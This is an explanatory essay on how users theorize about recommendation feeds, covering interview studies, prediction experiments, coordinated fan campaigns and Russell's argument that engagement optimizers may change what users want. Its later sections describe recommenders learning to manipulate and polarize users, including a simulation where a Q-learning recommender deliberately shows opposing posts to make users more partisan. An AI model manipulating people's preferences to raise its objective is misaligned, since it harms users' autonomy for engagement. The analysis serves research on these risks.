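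Users who believe the algorithm is hostile to their group may be right that the group loses viewers, even if the software has no hostility. Suppose viewers finish 50% of the videos by one group of dancers and 45% of equally good videos by another group, because some viewers are prejudiced. A model that accurately predicts whether people will finish a video will give the second group lower scores, even if nobody designed it to. A company could also suppress a group deliberately through its moderation rules, but then the purpose would belong to the people who wrote the rules. The dancers would lose viewers in both cases, so showing that the software has no hostile aim does not answer their complaint.

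### Blaming the company, the newcomers or a friend

In June 2026 the Chinese app Xiaohongshu, whose users are widely thought to be mostly women, launched a World Cup channel. Many users concluded that the company was trying to attract men. In *Making Sense of Audience Change*, Zhou and Zhou (2026) analysed 262 comments from eight popular discussions of the change. Some commenters said the company was preparing to go public and needed to grow. One was still getting football after clicking "not interested" at least fifty times, and said you could really see "Xiaohongshu's anxiety". The app and the company share a name, so the commenter could have meant either the software or its managers.

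Seventy of the comments both named a cause and described a response. The responses differed greatly depending on the cause.

| Cause named | Filtering or relying on a personalized feed | Blocking, reporting, confronting or excluding people | Teaching or accommodating norms | Withdrawing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 38 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 41 |
| Male newcomers or the community | 2 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 23 |
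| Platform or its commercial aims | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Zhou and Zhou do not claim that the explanations caused the responses. Some of the association may come from how they sorted the comments. For example, someone who wrote that a strong "information bubble" kept football fans out of their feed could be naming the algorithm as both cause and solution. Still, the commenters who named the algorithm mostly treated it as a tool. They adjusted it or relied on it, and none responded mainly by explaining how to behave, as some did with the newcomers.

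*Don't Mess Up My Algorithm* (Song, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 young adults in South Korea who exchanged memes with friends through Instagram's private messages. They also made this distinction. Many believed that if they opened, liked or finished watching a meme from a friend, Instagram would recommend more like it. This could be welcome, as when one participant who had been hoping for more goats got them in their feed after a friend began sending goat videos. When the memes were unwelcome, participants felt that the friend's taste had spread to their own feed, which the researchers call "algorithmic contagion".

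One participant suspected a friend of sending unpleasant memes "with bad intentions", so that the friend wouldn't be the only one disgusted, and responded by clicking "Not Interested" more often. The participant attributed a motive to the friend but treated the algorithm as only reacting to signals. The phrase "my algorithm" also makes it sound like a possession that someone else can spoil. But 18 of the 21 participants did little to protect it, using "Not Interested" only on particular posts or scrolling past, partly because blocking a friend would damage the friendship. Song and colleagues did not test whether private messages affect recommendations. They also asked about this belief when choosing participants, so their interviews can't show how common it is.

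### Figure of speech or literal belief?

People may not have a settled view of whether the algorithm has aims. DeVito and colleagues draw on cognitive science research which found that folk theories are often fragmentary, that people care little about making them consistent, and that one person can hold several at once. A user might therefore describe Spotify as a buddy at one time and as a database at another. Researchers could still find out how much of the personification a user would act on.

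A user who says, "The algorithm wants me to be angry," may mean it literally, or she may mean that she gets annoying posts because she responds to them. To find out which, a researcher could ask her what would happen if she stopped responding to anything that annoyed her. If she means it literally, she should expect the algorithm to keep looking for new ways to provoke her. Otherwise, she should expect to see fewer annoying posts.

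The researcher could also tell her that the annoying posts appeared because an engineer had given comments more weight. If she now blames only the engineer or the company, she was probably using "the algorithm" as shorthand for them. If she still holds the software partly responsible, she may believe that it has aims of its own.

One of the Spotify users described telling streaming services "Not this" while deleting songs. Her behaviour is harder to interpret, because deleting a song makes sense whether she is correcting a machine or talking to someone. Mental language can also be useful without being literal. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed a driver who said his partly automated car braked at the top of a hill because it "couldn't see" the road ahead, so he knew when to be ready to take over.

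If people took personifying language literally, reading it might change whom they blame. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with 815 American adults, 381 of whom read seven or eight pages about recommender systems in one of two versions. One version called recommenders "smart engines" that make predictions and influence what people buy, while the other described them as algorithms that companies use for these purposes. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms, and answered questions on subjects including loss of control to AI.

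The researchers compared whether the results better fitted the hypothesis that the wording made no difference or the hypothesis that it made some. For recommenders, the results fitted "no difference" better on ten of the 13 measures, including the responsibility of developers, the responsibility of the AI system and the loss of human control. The other three were inconclusive. So readers seem not to have moved blame from companies to software just because a text used the software as the subject of its verbs.

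Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, to check that reading could change people's answers at all. They became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. But their views on the responsibility of users and developers hardly changed, so it is less certain that the survey could have detected a change in blame. The personification was also mild ("smart engine" is much weaker than "demon"), and participants read it only once. Someone who comes up with "demon" on their own may mean more by it than someone who only reads it.

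### Two opposite errors

Some Facebook users thought they saw everything their friends posted, not realizing that anyone was optimizing the feed. According to Stanford's *Folk Theories of Cyber-Social Systems and their Implications for Privacy*, this mistake was common enough that many people were surprised when they learned from news of an experiment on emotions that Facebook was altering feeds.

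People who know about the algorithm can make a subtler version of this mistake. Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) describe TikTok users who see the algorithm as a crystal that reflects different sides of themselves. In a video that Cotter and colleagues discuss, a man recommends looking at a date's For You page because it mirrors how that person wishes the world were. Comparing the feed to a mirror leaves out the algorithm's objective. If a feed rewards watch time, it may show someone more car crashes because they find it hard to look away, and anyone who treats the feed as a mirror would conclude that the person likes car crashes.

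The opposite error is to credit the software with knowledge or ill will it lacks, as in the all-seeing "Eye of Providence" theory of Facebook. Users who believe a feed knows them deeply may trust its recommendations too much. Cotter and colleagues worry that this could make commercial, political and health messages more persuasive, though they did not test this. Users who think the feed dislikes them may waste months trying to learn what they did wrong.

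Both errors are easy to make when a creator's views suddenly fall. For example, a baker whose bread videos usually get about 20,000 views each might take a week off and find that her next three get about 2,000 each. She may overlook the ranking and conclude that her followers are tired of her, or personify it and conclude that the algorithm is punishing her for the week off.

A ranked feed can turn a small change in score into a large change in views, so even a 90% drop can have a small cause. On X, which shows 35 posts at a time, a post that slips from 30th to 40th place in many people's rankings disappears from all of those feeds. The baker's drop has several possible explanations, some of which involve a purpose.

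| Explanation | Whose purpose? | What she should expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| The new videos are less interesting | Nobody's | People who do see them stop watching sooner |
| The company changed its weights | The company's, though probably not aimed at her | Similar creators lose views at about the same time |
| A filter wrongly flagged her account | The company meant to catch rule-breakers | Views return if the company corrects the mistake |
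| The model learned from viewers' prejudice | Nobody at the company need have intended it | Equally good videos by creators from other groups do better |
| The algorithm is punishing her | The software's | Her views stay low even if viewers respond as well as before |

She can check some of this herself, for example by comparing how long people watched the old and new videos, or by asking other bakers about their view counts. But there may be several causes at once, and some of the explanations predict the same results. A wrongly flagged account would also get few views even if viewers responded well, so persistently low views would not show that the software was punishing her.

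Prejudice is especially hard for a creator to detect from her own account, because she can't post the same video as a different person. Many creators and viewers do suspect it. Ungless (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, surveyed 627 TikTok users in the United Kingdom and found that marginalized users often felt censored for content that broke no rules. *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* extends the identity strainer theory with the experiences of Black femme creators, whom the platform seemed to push into stereotyped roles. These reports are a good reason to investigate, but researchers would need to compare the reach of similar videos by different creators to tell suppression from an ordinary drop in views.

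The punishment theory is also hard to disprove if the baker never says what would end the punishment. She can say that the algorithm has forgiven her if her views recover after a month of regular posting, and that it is still angry if they don't.

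## How well do users' theories predict what a feed will do?

Explaining a view count afterwards, as the baker could, is easier than predicting which of two posts a feed will rank higher. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) asked 1,250 people in the United States to make such predictions. The researchers had built the feeds, so they could check every answer.

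### Three conditions for a predictable feed

Each participant studied a feed of political posts from X ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without being told how the algorithm worked. The feed began with six posts from the top eighth of the ranking and six from the bottom eighth, each shown with its likes, views, replies, reposts and date. Participants then answered ten practice questions with feedback and 30 test questions without it. For each question, they saw one post from the top eighth and one from the bottom eighth and chose which the algorithm would put first. Someone guessing would get about half right.

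The researchers preregistered their hypothesis, publishing it before they collected the data. They expected people to predict an algorithm well only if the algorithm met three conditions.

- **Available:** the idea behind the ranking comes easily to mind. One algorithm ranked posts by the share of their punctuation marks that were commas. This is easy to calculate, but hardly anyone looking at a political feed would think of it.
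- **Compact:** a person can hold the rule in mind as a single idea. Another algorithm took a post's likes, subtracted twenty times its reposts and divided the result by its views. All three numbers were on display, but the formula does not correspond to any familiar idea.
- **Aligned:** the software applies the idea as the person would. A third algorithm ranked posts by how caring they were, using a language model that was only moderately good at recognizing this in political posts. A participant could guess the idea correctly and still disagree with the ranking.

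Five of the algorithms met all three conditions. They ranked posts by likes, recency, severe toxicity, writing quality, and how far a post was presented as fact. Participants predicted these correctly 85% of the time on average, compared with 54% for the other 20 algorithms. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for each of the five and at most 61.6% for each of the other 20. Meeting one or two of the conditions made no detectable difference.

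Three of the five predictable algorithms relied on neural networks, while some of the unpredictable ones only counted pronouns or commas. So people can predict complicated software if it does something they already understand, such as spotting an extremely rude post.

The third condition is close to being part of the definition of predicting well, because someone who has found the right idea and applies it just as the software does will answer correctly. The more informative result is that only 133 of the 1,250 participants described the rule completely or nearly so. Of those 133, 125 had one of the five predictable algorithms. Participants who described the rule completely got 97.5% of their answers right.

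Real feeds are probably harder to predict than the 85% suggests. Users rarely see the posts at the bottom of a ranking, so they have to explain small differences between posts that all ranked highly. The experiment also used the same ranking for everyone who saw a given algorithm. Popowski and colleagues think that "it picks what I like" might be a good theory of a personalized feed, but they did not test it.

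### Falling back on engagement

Participants who could not find the rule usually named whatever was easiest to notice. Among those whose algorithm did not use engagement, 44% thought it did. Smaller shares wrongly named posting time (19%), political leaning (17%) and controversy (6%). Participants whose theory was completely wrong got 55% of their answers right, little better than guessing.

Many participants knew they were unsure. They rated their confidence several times during the test, but Popowski and colleagues discuss it mainly using written comments, such as "I'm still not sure" and "it was ranked by X and Y? idk." Another 85 people said they had no idea how the algorithm worked.

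The researchers also found some unwarranted confidence, especially in theories that loosely combined several factors. More than 50 participants started with a simple theory, got practice questions wrong, and added more factors. One began with posting time, then added replies, reposts and likes. People seldom said how the factors combined, so some combination could nearly always explain the last mistake. This makes a theory hard to disprove, but also hard to apply to a new pair of posts.

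The theory "It shows what gets engagement" has a similar weakness when people apply it to real platforms. It comes to mind easily because counts of likes and replies appear under posts and users often hear that feeds reward engagement. But users seldom know how much weight each action carries. In the fictional feed described earlier, the theory fits the order of posts both before and after the weights changed, so a user could not have used it to predict which order to expect.

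The visible counts can also mislead on platforms such as X, where the ranking depends on predictions about each viewer. A post with 50,000 likes can rank low for someone who never responds to its subject. The theory is most useful when posts differ greatly in popularity and every count puts them in the same order. In the experiment's likes condition, participants could rank the pairs by likes, replies, reposts or views and get the same answers.

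Popowski and colleagues suggest that platforms could give users a more exact idea of engagement by explaining the weights in more detail. They add that companies may be reluctant, because people could use the information to game the ranking.

### When an explanation upsets a theory

Explaining a system can also make people less sure of it. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, studied this with the E-meter, a tool that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. Like a feed, it had a hidden rule that people tried to work out. The software gave each of 600 words a positive or negative weight and added up the weights of those in the text. One version showed only a gauge with the overall rating, and the other also coloured each word by its weight.

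The title quotes a student who had used the gauge and assumed that the E-meter compared the number of positive and negative words. When the student saw the coloured words, the numbers did not fit this theory. The theory was nearly right, except that one strongly negative word, such as "angry", could outweigh several mildly positive ones. Another student noticed the same mismatch and worked out that some words counted for more than others.

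The researchers then tested 41 people online, each of whom wrote about an emotional experience using one version of the E-meter. Those who saw only the gauge judged the E-meter less accurate the more its rating differed from their own, with a correlation of −0.90. Among people who saw the coloured words, the correlation was only −0.18, too weak to distinguish from zero in so small a group.

The coloured words made the E-meter seem less accurate to people whose expectations had matched the overall rating, and more accurate to people whose expectations had not. One person noticed that it treated "thrilled" as very positive in "I was not thrilled". Someone satisfied with the overall rating might never have looked for such a mistake. But a person who thought the rating was wrong could at least see that the software was responding to their words and not, as some gauge users suspected, to their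 typing speed.

In *Progressive Disclosure*, a companion paper, Springer and Whittaker (2018) had 74 people use both versions. Beforehand, participants expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards they split 37 to 37 over which they would rather use again. Nearly a quarter of those who chose the plain gauge said it considered the whole text or its context. Hiding the workings had led them to credit the software with an ability it did not have, since both versions ran the same model, which scored words one at a time.

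Neither paper measured whether people could predict the E-meter's next rating. Losing confidence in the E-meter may be a sign that an explanation has worked, because someone who trusts it less after seeing it misread "not thrilled" has learned something true about it and can probably predict its mistakes better than someone who still admires it.

### Trying to steer one's own feed

Most people who form theories about a feed want to change what it shows them. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms, mainly Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu. Twenty-one marked posts as "Not interested", but people also tried to influence their feeds through ordinary actions: 20 deliberately ignored or swiped past posts, 19 searched for something to see more of it, and 12 left the app for a while or switched to another. One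 man spent longer on snowboarding videos than on badminton videos so that the software would pick up his new interest. Another participant talked loudly about subjects near the phone, hoping the app was listening.

Many participants saw their feeds change after a search, but the changes were often slow or too broad. One woman searched for exam centres and got posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious. Another had moved on from the anime *Haikyuu!!* and searched for a different series, but her feed kept filling with *Haikyuu!!*. As with likes, the data do not include the reason for a search, so the software can treat a one-off question as a lasting interest.

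These reports do not show which actions worked. One man's feed filled with posts about AI after he watched a couple of videos about OpenAI. He stopped using the app for a while and found fewer posts about AI when he came back. His absence may have changed the ranking, or people may have been posting less about it by then.

A feeling of control is not enough evidence either. Springer and Whittaker cite an earlier experiment in which people were more satisfied with their news feed when they had controls that did nothing. Switching off personalization had one of the clearer effects among the actions in the interviews. Three people tried it on Xiaohongshu, found the feed much less relevant, and eventually turned personalization back on.

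### Acting together

A single user's likes have little effect on what other people see, but thousands of users can coordinate. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on two years spent with 43 organizers from 12 Chinese fan clubs that work to make pop idols more visible. The organizers discuss how each platform's ranking works and write instructions for ordinary fans, who then like, comment and repost, often every day. The organizers revise their tactics after seeing the results.

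The organizers estimated that about 10% of a club's followers join in on a normal day, 3 to 5% take on more complicated tasks, and up to 20% help with a major event such as an album release. For a club with 500,000 followers, that would be about 50,000 people on a normal day and up to 100,000 for an album. These figures are guesses, and the organizers have some incentive to guess high.

The platforms' responses are better evidence that fans can affect rankings, because companies have little reason to change a rule that nobody has exploited. In December 2020, Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, moved entertainment to a separate trending list after fans had repeatedly pushed their idols up the main one. In 2023, the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays, which fans had been using to lift songs. But a trending list or music chart is easier to understand than a personalized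 feed, because it is the same for everyone and depends heavily on counts. Success on a chart therefore does not show that the same theory would work on Douyin.

Some users coordinate to help people whose posts they think the algorithm suppresses. On TikTok, for example, readers have organized to engage more with books by marginalized authors. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2026), Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. They then built a mathematical model to find out when this should work.

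The model starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each item. Each cell shows how much the user would engage with the item if they followed their own taste, but users can pretend to like an item more than they do. The recommender cannot learn every cell, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in what users report. It does this by taking a singular value decomposition of the table and dropping every component whose singular value is at or below a cut-off. It then recommends to each user the item with the highest value in their row of the simplified table.

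Suppose 100 users rate a bestseller 5 and a niche novel 0, while four others rate the novel 5 and the bestseller 0. The strength of each group's pattern is 5 times the square root of its size, which is 50 for the large group and 10 for the small one. If the recommender ignores patterns weaker than 15, it drops the small group's pattern and shows all 104 people the bestseller. Now suppose some of the 100 try to help by rating the novel 4.

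| Helpers | Strength of the second pattern | What the four readers see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | Bestseller |
| 5 | 13.3 | Bestseller |
| 10 | 15.6 | Novel |
| 50 | 20.5 | Novel |
| 100 | 7.8 | Bestseller |

Ten helpers are enough, and they still see the bestseller because they rate it higher. But the protest fails if all 100 join in. The novel then looks like one more book that fans of the bestseller enjoy, and the four readers' separate taste is again too weak for the recommender to keep.

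Fedorova and colleagues prove a general version of the first problem. If the cut-off falls between the strengths of the majority's and minority's patterns, and everyone engages honestly, every majority user gets a favourite item and every minority user gets a popular item they do not want. Their main result is that a protest is certain to help if the helpers rate the niche item below their own favourites and the boost still clears the cut-off after a deduction for overlap with what the helpers already like. The niche item's fans then get it, majority users keep their favourites, and nobody gets a worse recommendation. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since the successful protests in the table do not meet them.

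The protest also benefits a platform that values total engagement. In the example, ten helpers add 40 points of engagement by pretending to like the novel. Because pretended interest counts as engagement here, people can protest against a recommender and raise its score at the same time.

The researchers also tested the idea on records from Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. They trained a small language model to pick two books out of four for each user, then retrained it on data in which many readers of popular books had added niche ones. Before this simulated protest, the model picked one niche author's book for only about 10% of the 21 test users who wanted it. Afterward, it picked the book for all of them in two of the three versions and for about 90% in the other, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But 80% of the popular-book readers took part in the simulation, while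 the fan organizers estimated 20% for a major event. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller protests to work too, but did not test them.

### Right predictions from a wrong mechanism

TikTok users who believe in the "identity strainer" think the algorithm suppresses people like them. In Fedorova and colleagues' model, a minority does get worse recommendations and coordinated engagement can help, as the theory predicts. But the model's recommender has no information about anyone's identity and no rule against any group. It drops weak patterns because its capacity to learn is limited. Users who coordinate their engagement in protest could therefore be right about what happens and what to do about it, but wrong about the cause.

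In the prediction experiment, about 8% of participants got at least 80% of their answers right with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the actual rule. Someone guessing on 30 questions would do this well less than once in a thousand attempts, so luck cannot explain these scores. One woman put the post with fewer words first and got 87% right, although her algorithm used likes, reposts and views. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns did almost perfectly by ranking posts from certain dates lower. In the posts they saw, these features happened to go together.

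A theory like this works only while the features stay correlated. In an earlier version of the experiment, people were unexpectedly good at predicting an algorithm that divided likes by views. Popowski and colleagues read their explanations and found that many had used unrelated rules that happened to give the right answers. Accuracy fell in another study with posts chosen to break those correlations. Users of a real feed cannot choose the posts this way, and may not discover that a theory is wrong until the platform or its content changes.

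The same caution applies to theories that give the algorithm a goal. People who use them take what philosophers call the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Such a theory can replace a long list of weights with a short sentence. For example, "It wants to keep me watching" correctly suggests that a gripping video will rank above a dull one. But these theories can also be too vague to help. Popowski and colleagues point out that believing a platform shows what it wants people to see helps users make sense of a feed afterwards, but is less useful for predicting it.

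Even a precise theory that predicted the feed successfully would not show what mechanism produces it. In the earlier example of a ten-minute video and a six-minute one that leads to more watching, someone who thinks YouTube wants to keep people on the site should expect the six-minute video to rank first, while a myopic recommender would put the ten-minute one first. The two theories would make the same prediction for most pairs of videos, so a viewer could predict rankings correctly for years without learning which theory was true. And if the six-minute video did come first, the reason might be only that an engineer had added a bonus for videos that people tend to follow with another.

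## Why might an engagement optimizer change what its users want?

Some users think that a feed is changing them to hold their attention. The computer scientist Stuart Russell reached a similar conclusion in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) by asking what would score highest on the feed's objective. He argues that software that maximizes clicks can get more of them by changing what a user likes than by learning what the user likes and showing more of it.

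Russell treats a feed that changes what its users want as one case of a wider problem. People can seldom write down everything they care about, so a machine that pursues a fixed objective may sacrifice whatever they left out. If a feed's objective counts only clicks, for example, a change in someone's politics doesn't affect its score. In a short paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell writes that feeds with a long-term objective will "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable".

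### Russell's argument and the objections to it

The argument has four premises:

1. The objective is clicks, or something close to clicks, such as time on the platform.
2. Users who are easier to predict yield more clicks.
3. Some content makes users easier to predict.
4. An optimizer finds whatever raises its objective.

If all four are true, the recommender will start showing content that makes its users more predictable, even if nobody at the company intended this. The software does not have to understand people to do so. "These algorithms are not very intelligent," Russell said in a lecture quoted in Computing's *Social media*. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he explained that the algorithm represents a person only as a click history, such as the last 1,000 items shown and whether the person clicked each one. Training adjusts the policy to raise the long-term rate of clicking.

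Russell's argument depends on the system optimizing for long-term clicks. A myopic system isn't rewarded for what the user will click next month, though it may still change users, as the next section discusses. The formulas that X and Meta have described are mostly myopic, which is a good reason to doubt that their objective is long-term clicks.

Other companies have moved closer to it. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe a system at Pinterest, where users browse and save images called pins. Ideally, the engineers would train it to maximize how often users come back, but returns are rare and delayed, and it is hard to tell which recommendation caused them. So the engineers looked for behaviour that predicts returning, and gave each pin credit for the saves, downloads and screenshots that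 follow it, with less credit for later ones. Pinterest now uses rewards of this sort in its home feed, related pins, search and notifications. A pin can therefore score well because of what it leads to, as Russell's argument requires. But the reward only counts actions within the same session, so it gives no direct credit for a change of taste that increases engagement only months later.

Predictability helps a recommender get more clicks when a person's interests vary. Suppose a woman wants to read about cycling on half her visits and cookery on the other half, and clicks 60% of the posts that suit her mood and none of the others. A recommender that can't detect her mood gets clicks on 30% of posts, whichever subject it picks. If she lost interest in cookery and always wanted cycling, it would get clicks on 60%. Predictability doesn't always lead to clicks, though, since a user who ignores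 every post is perfectly predictable but never clicks.

On the podcast, Russell spoke of turning people into somebody "more susceptible to clicking", which suits the argument better than "predictable". Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a taste could also generate more engagement because it is stronger, or because the platform has more posts to satisfy it. Russell's example is that people with extreme political views click more predictably. That may be true, but only data about their clicks can settle it.

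In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), Zach Freitas-Groff questioned whether content changes what people want. For example, recommending a YouTube channel to someone who has never come across it may lead to many predictable clicks on later videos, but the person may have learned only that the channel exists. Ozzie Gooen replied that information and preferences are hard to separate, and asked which of the two a division over abortion would reflect.

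A recommender's own mistakes can make it even harder to tell whether a user's tastes have changed or only their clicks. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a system that underestimates how much a user likes a category and so rarely shows it, which gives the user few chances to correct the estimate. If a temporary campaign then boosts the category, clicks rise and may stay up afterwards, even though the user liked it all along. An objective that counts clicks rewards the boost whether or not the user's tastes changed, but only a change in tastes would support Russell's conclusion.

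People may also change back. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) draws on hedonic adaptation, the psychological idea that people return to a baseline opinion after a temporary change. It also considers users who protect their existing tastes by deliberately ignoring some recommendations.

Freitas-Groff mainly objects to the premise that the optimizer will learn to make users more predictable. He accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users, but doubts that feeds were already doing so. He argues that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would be swamped by noise in the data and by the larger gain from showing people what they already like.

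The training data also limit what a recommender can learn about changing its users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender learned from records of what an earlier policy had shown. Engineers can reweight such records to estimate how a new policy would do, but they cannot estimate the result of showing a video that the old policy never showed. If the old policy never showed any user the months of videos needed to change their tastes, the records contain no evidence that doing so would increase engagement. In live tests the method changed watch time by less than 1%. That can be worth a lot to a site as large as YouTube, but it does not show whether any of the gain came from changing viewers' tastes.

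Russell has been more cautious about the evidence than about the argument. *Human Compatible* lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. On the podcast, however, he said that the companies hold the data that would settle the question, and that outsiders' evidence is suggestive but "not conclusive". When he said that algorithms have learned to manipulate people, he added that this was according to mathematical models he and his colleagues had built.

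### Hobby posts and partisan posts

A small model can illustrate when changing a user increases engagement. Suppose a user clicks hobby posts with probability 0.32 and partisan posts with probability 0.30. Each partisan post shown has a probability *q* of permanently raising the user's chance of clicking partisan posts to 0.60. The recommender must choose one kind of post and show only that kind.

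Before the *t*-th partisan post, the user has seen *t* − 1 of them and is still unchanged with probability (1 − *q*)^(*t* − 1). The chance of a click on that post is therefore 0.60 − 0.30 × (1 − *q*)^(*t* − 1). Adding this up over *T* posts gives

expected clicks = 0.60*T* − 0.30 × [1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*] / *q*

For hobby posts the total is simply 0.32*T*.

| Chance of change per partisan post | Posts shown | Clicks if always hobby | Clicks if always partisan |
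|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.2 | 4.05 |
| 0.002 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.03 |
| 0.002 | 100 | 32 | 32.8 |

If only one post is shown, a hobby post gets more expected clicks than a partisan one, however easily the user changes. If one partisan post in ten changes the user, a series of partisan posts has the higher expected total by the third post. If only one in 500 does, the partisan total is lower after 10 posts but higher after 100. In that case, each of the first 35 partisan posts has a lower expected click rate than a hobby post. Later ones have a higher rate, and the partisan total passes the hobby total at the 71st post.

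Whether the objective rewards changing the user therefore depends on how long the horizon is relative to how quickly the user changes. However small *q* is, partisan posts get more clicks over a long enough horizon, because the user almost certainly changes eventually and then clicks nearly twice as often.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) generalize this result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They show that, under weak conditions, maximizing people's reactions over a long enough horizon always creates some incentive to influence them. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one. But seeing it makes him like them, and each later one earns 100 points. The loss and the gain cancel out over two steps, and over any longer horizon the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories.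 Carroll and colleagues warn that shortening the horizon is not a complete remedy, because other incentives to influence people can then appear.

The result for slow change also depends on the change being permanent. Suppose *q* is 0.002 and a changed user has a 3% chance of changing back with each further post. Then no more than about one user in 16 is changed at any time, and the average click rate on partisan posts never rises above 0.319, so hobby posts get more clicks over every horizon. At this *q*, partisan posts can get more clicks in the long run only if the chance of changing back is below 2.8% per post.

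### Is the gain too small to find?

The same model can be used to test Freitas-Groff's objection. In the comments on his post, he added (as zdgroff) that an algorithm would have to recommend many videos to change someone, and that the clicks on those videos must matter far more than the person's later behaviour. He is right about the relative sizes in the 100-post case. Of the 32.8 expected clicks on partisan posts, 30 would have happened even if the user had never changed, and 2.8 come from the change.

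But the recommender would have got 32 clicks from hobby posts, so it gives up only two clicks to gain 2.8. The size of the direct effect matters less than how much worse partisan posts are than the best alternative. If the user clicked hobby posts with probability 0.33 instead of 0.32, hobby posts would get more clicks over 100 posts. At a probability of 0.45, partisan posts would need about 800 posts to catch up. So the objection is strong for people whose feeds already contain something they like much better, and weaker for people who are nearly indifferent between the options.

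A company can detect the difference between the two policies by comparing averages across many users, even though noise makes it hard to see in one user's clicks. With partisan posts, a single user's total over 100 posts has a standard deviation of about eight clicks, ten times the difference between the policies. About 1,200 users in each group would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Platforms run much larger tests. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month experiment at Pinterest with around 12 million users per group, in which the new ranking raised clicks on pins that users had saved and come back to by 0.95% to 1.42%. The gain in the example is larger, at about 2.5%.

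The calculation assumes that somebody has already built the two policies and is comparing them, so it does not show that a learning system would discover the partisan policy by itself. A system that starts without them has to work out which of a hundred earlier posts made the user click more. This problem of delayed and uncertain credit led Pinterest's engineers to reward behaviour within a session. Noise is therefore a better objection to the claim that a system will learn to change people than to the claim that a company could notice when a policy that changes them does well.

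Even if partisan posts did take over a feed, the reason might be simpler. A commenter called reallyeli suggested that people may click on extreme political posts because they already find them interesting. A recommender that maximizes clicks would then show more of them, and users might become more extreme as a side effect. To tell the two explanations apart, reallyeli proposed offering the algorithm a choice between a post people are likely to click and one they are less likely to click but that polarizes those who do.

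The worked example has this form because partisan posts start out slightly less attractive than hobby posts. A recommender that had accurate click rates and still chose partisan posts would have to be choosing them for the later clicks. If the user clicked partisan posts with probability 0.35 from the start, the recommender would choose them whether or not it took later clicks into account, and watching the feed would not reveal which was true.

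### Teaching a recommender to polarize

Researchers have built simulated users to see whether a recommender would learn to change them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates people's opinions to increase long-term engagement (*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, first circulated in 2021).

Kasirzadeh and Evans begin with two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A model therefore needs a hidden variable for each user's real interests. Recommendations can affect this variable, which in turn affects later clicks and the reward the system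 receives for them. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" when such a path exists and the system can gain by using it.

Whether a system has learned to exploit tampering is a separate question. Their definition uses the earlier comparison between training with users whose tastes can change and training with users whose tastes stay fixed. A recommender exploits tampering if the two kinds of training would lead it to make different recommendations in at least one situation.

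The simulation has five users: two on the left, two on the right and one in the centre. Each user receives 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user begins with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. When the recommender shows left-wing users a right-wing post, their chance of clicking left-wing posts tends to rise, up to 75%. Right-wing users respond to left-wing posts in the same way, becoming more likely to click right-wing posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research that found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

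They trained the recommender by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward will follow each possible action in each situation. It earned one point per click, and its only inputs were how many posts from each source it had shown and how many of those the user had clicked. It learned a three-stage strategy for left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly tried out centrist and left-wing posts. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked. It spent the second half showing left-wing posts to users who were by then more likely to click them. It did the opposite with right-wing users, and showed the centrist, whom it could not polarize, mostly what that user liked from the start. It also used the strategy with four users it had not been trained on.

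The second stage is the best evidence of tampering, because right-wing posts were a poor way to get immediate clicks from left-wing users. But Kasirzadeh and Evans found that the recommender collected about as much reward as a crude policy that chose sources at random for the first 10 posts and then stayed with whichever had done best. They find this worrying, since the recommender kept learning to polarize people when a less manipulative policy would have done about as well. It could also mean that the incentive to tamper was weak, even in a simulation designed to contain one. The comparison is imperfect, because about three of the 10 random posts would have come from the opposing side and had some polarizing effect themselves.

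Kasirzadeh and Evans wanted to know whether the best policy involves tampering, so they chose a simple version of Q-learning that provably converges towards the best policy. Large platforms have to use approximate methods without this guarantee, so the result gives less support to the premise that a real optimizer would find the same policy.

### Moving users around a circle

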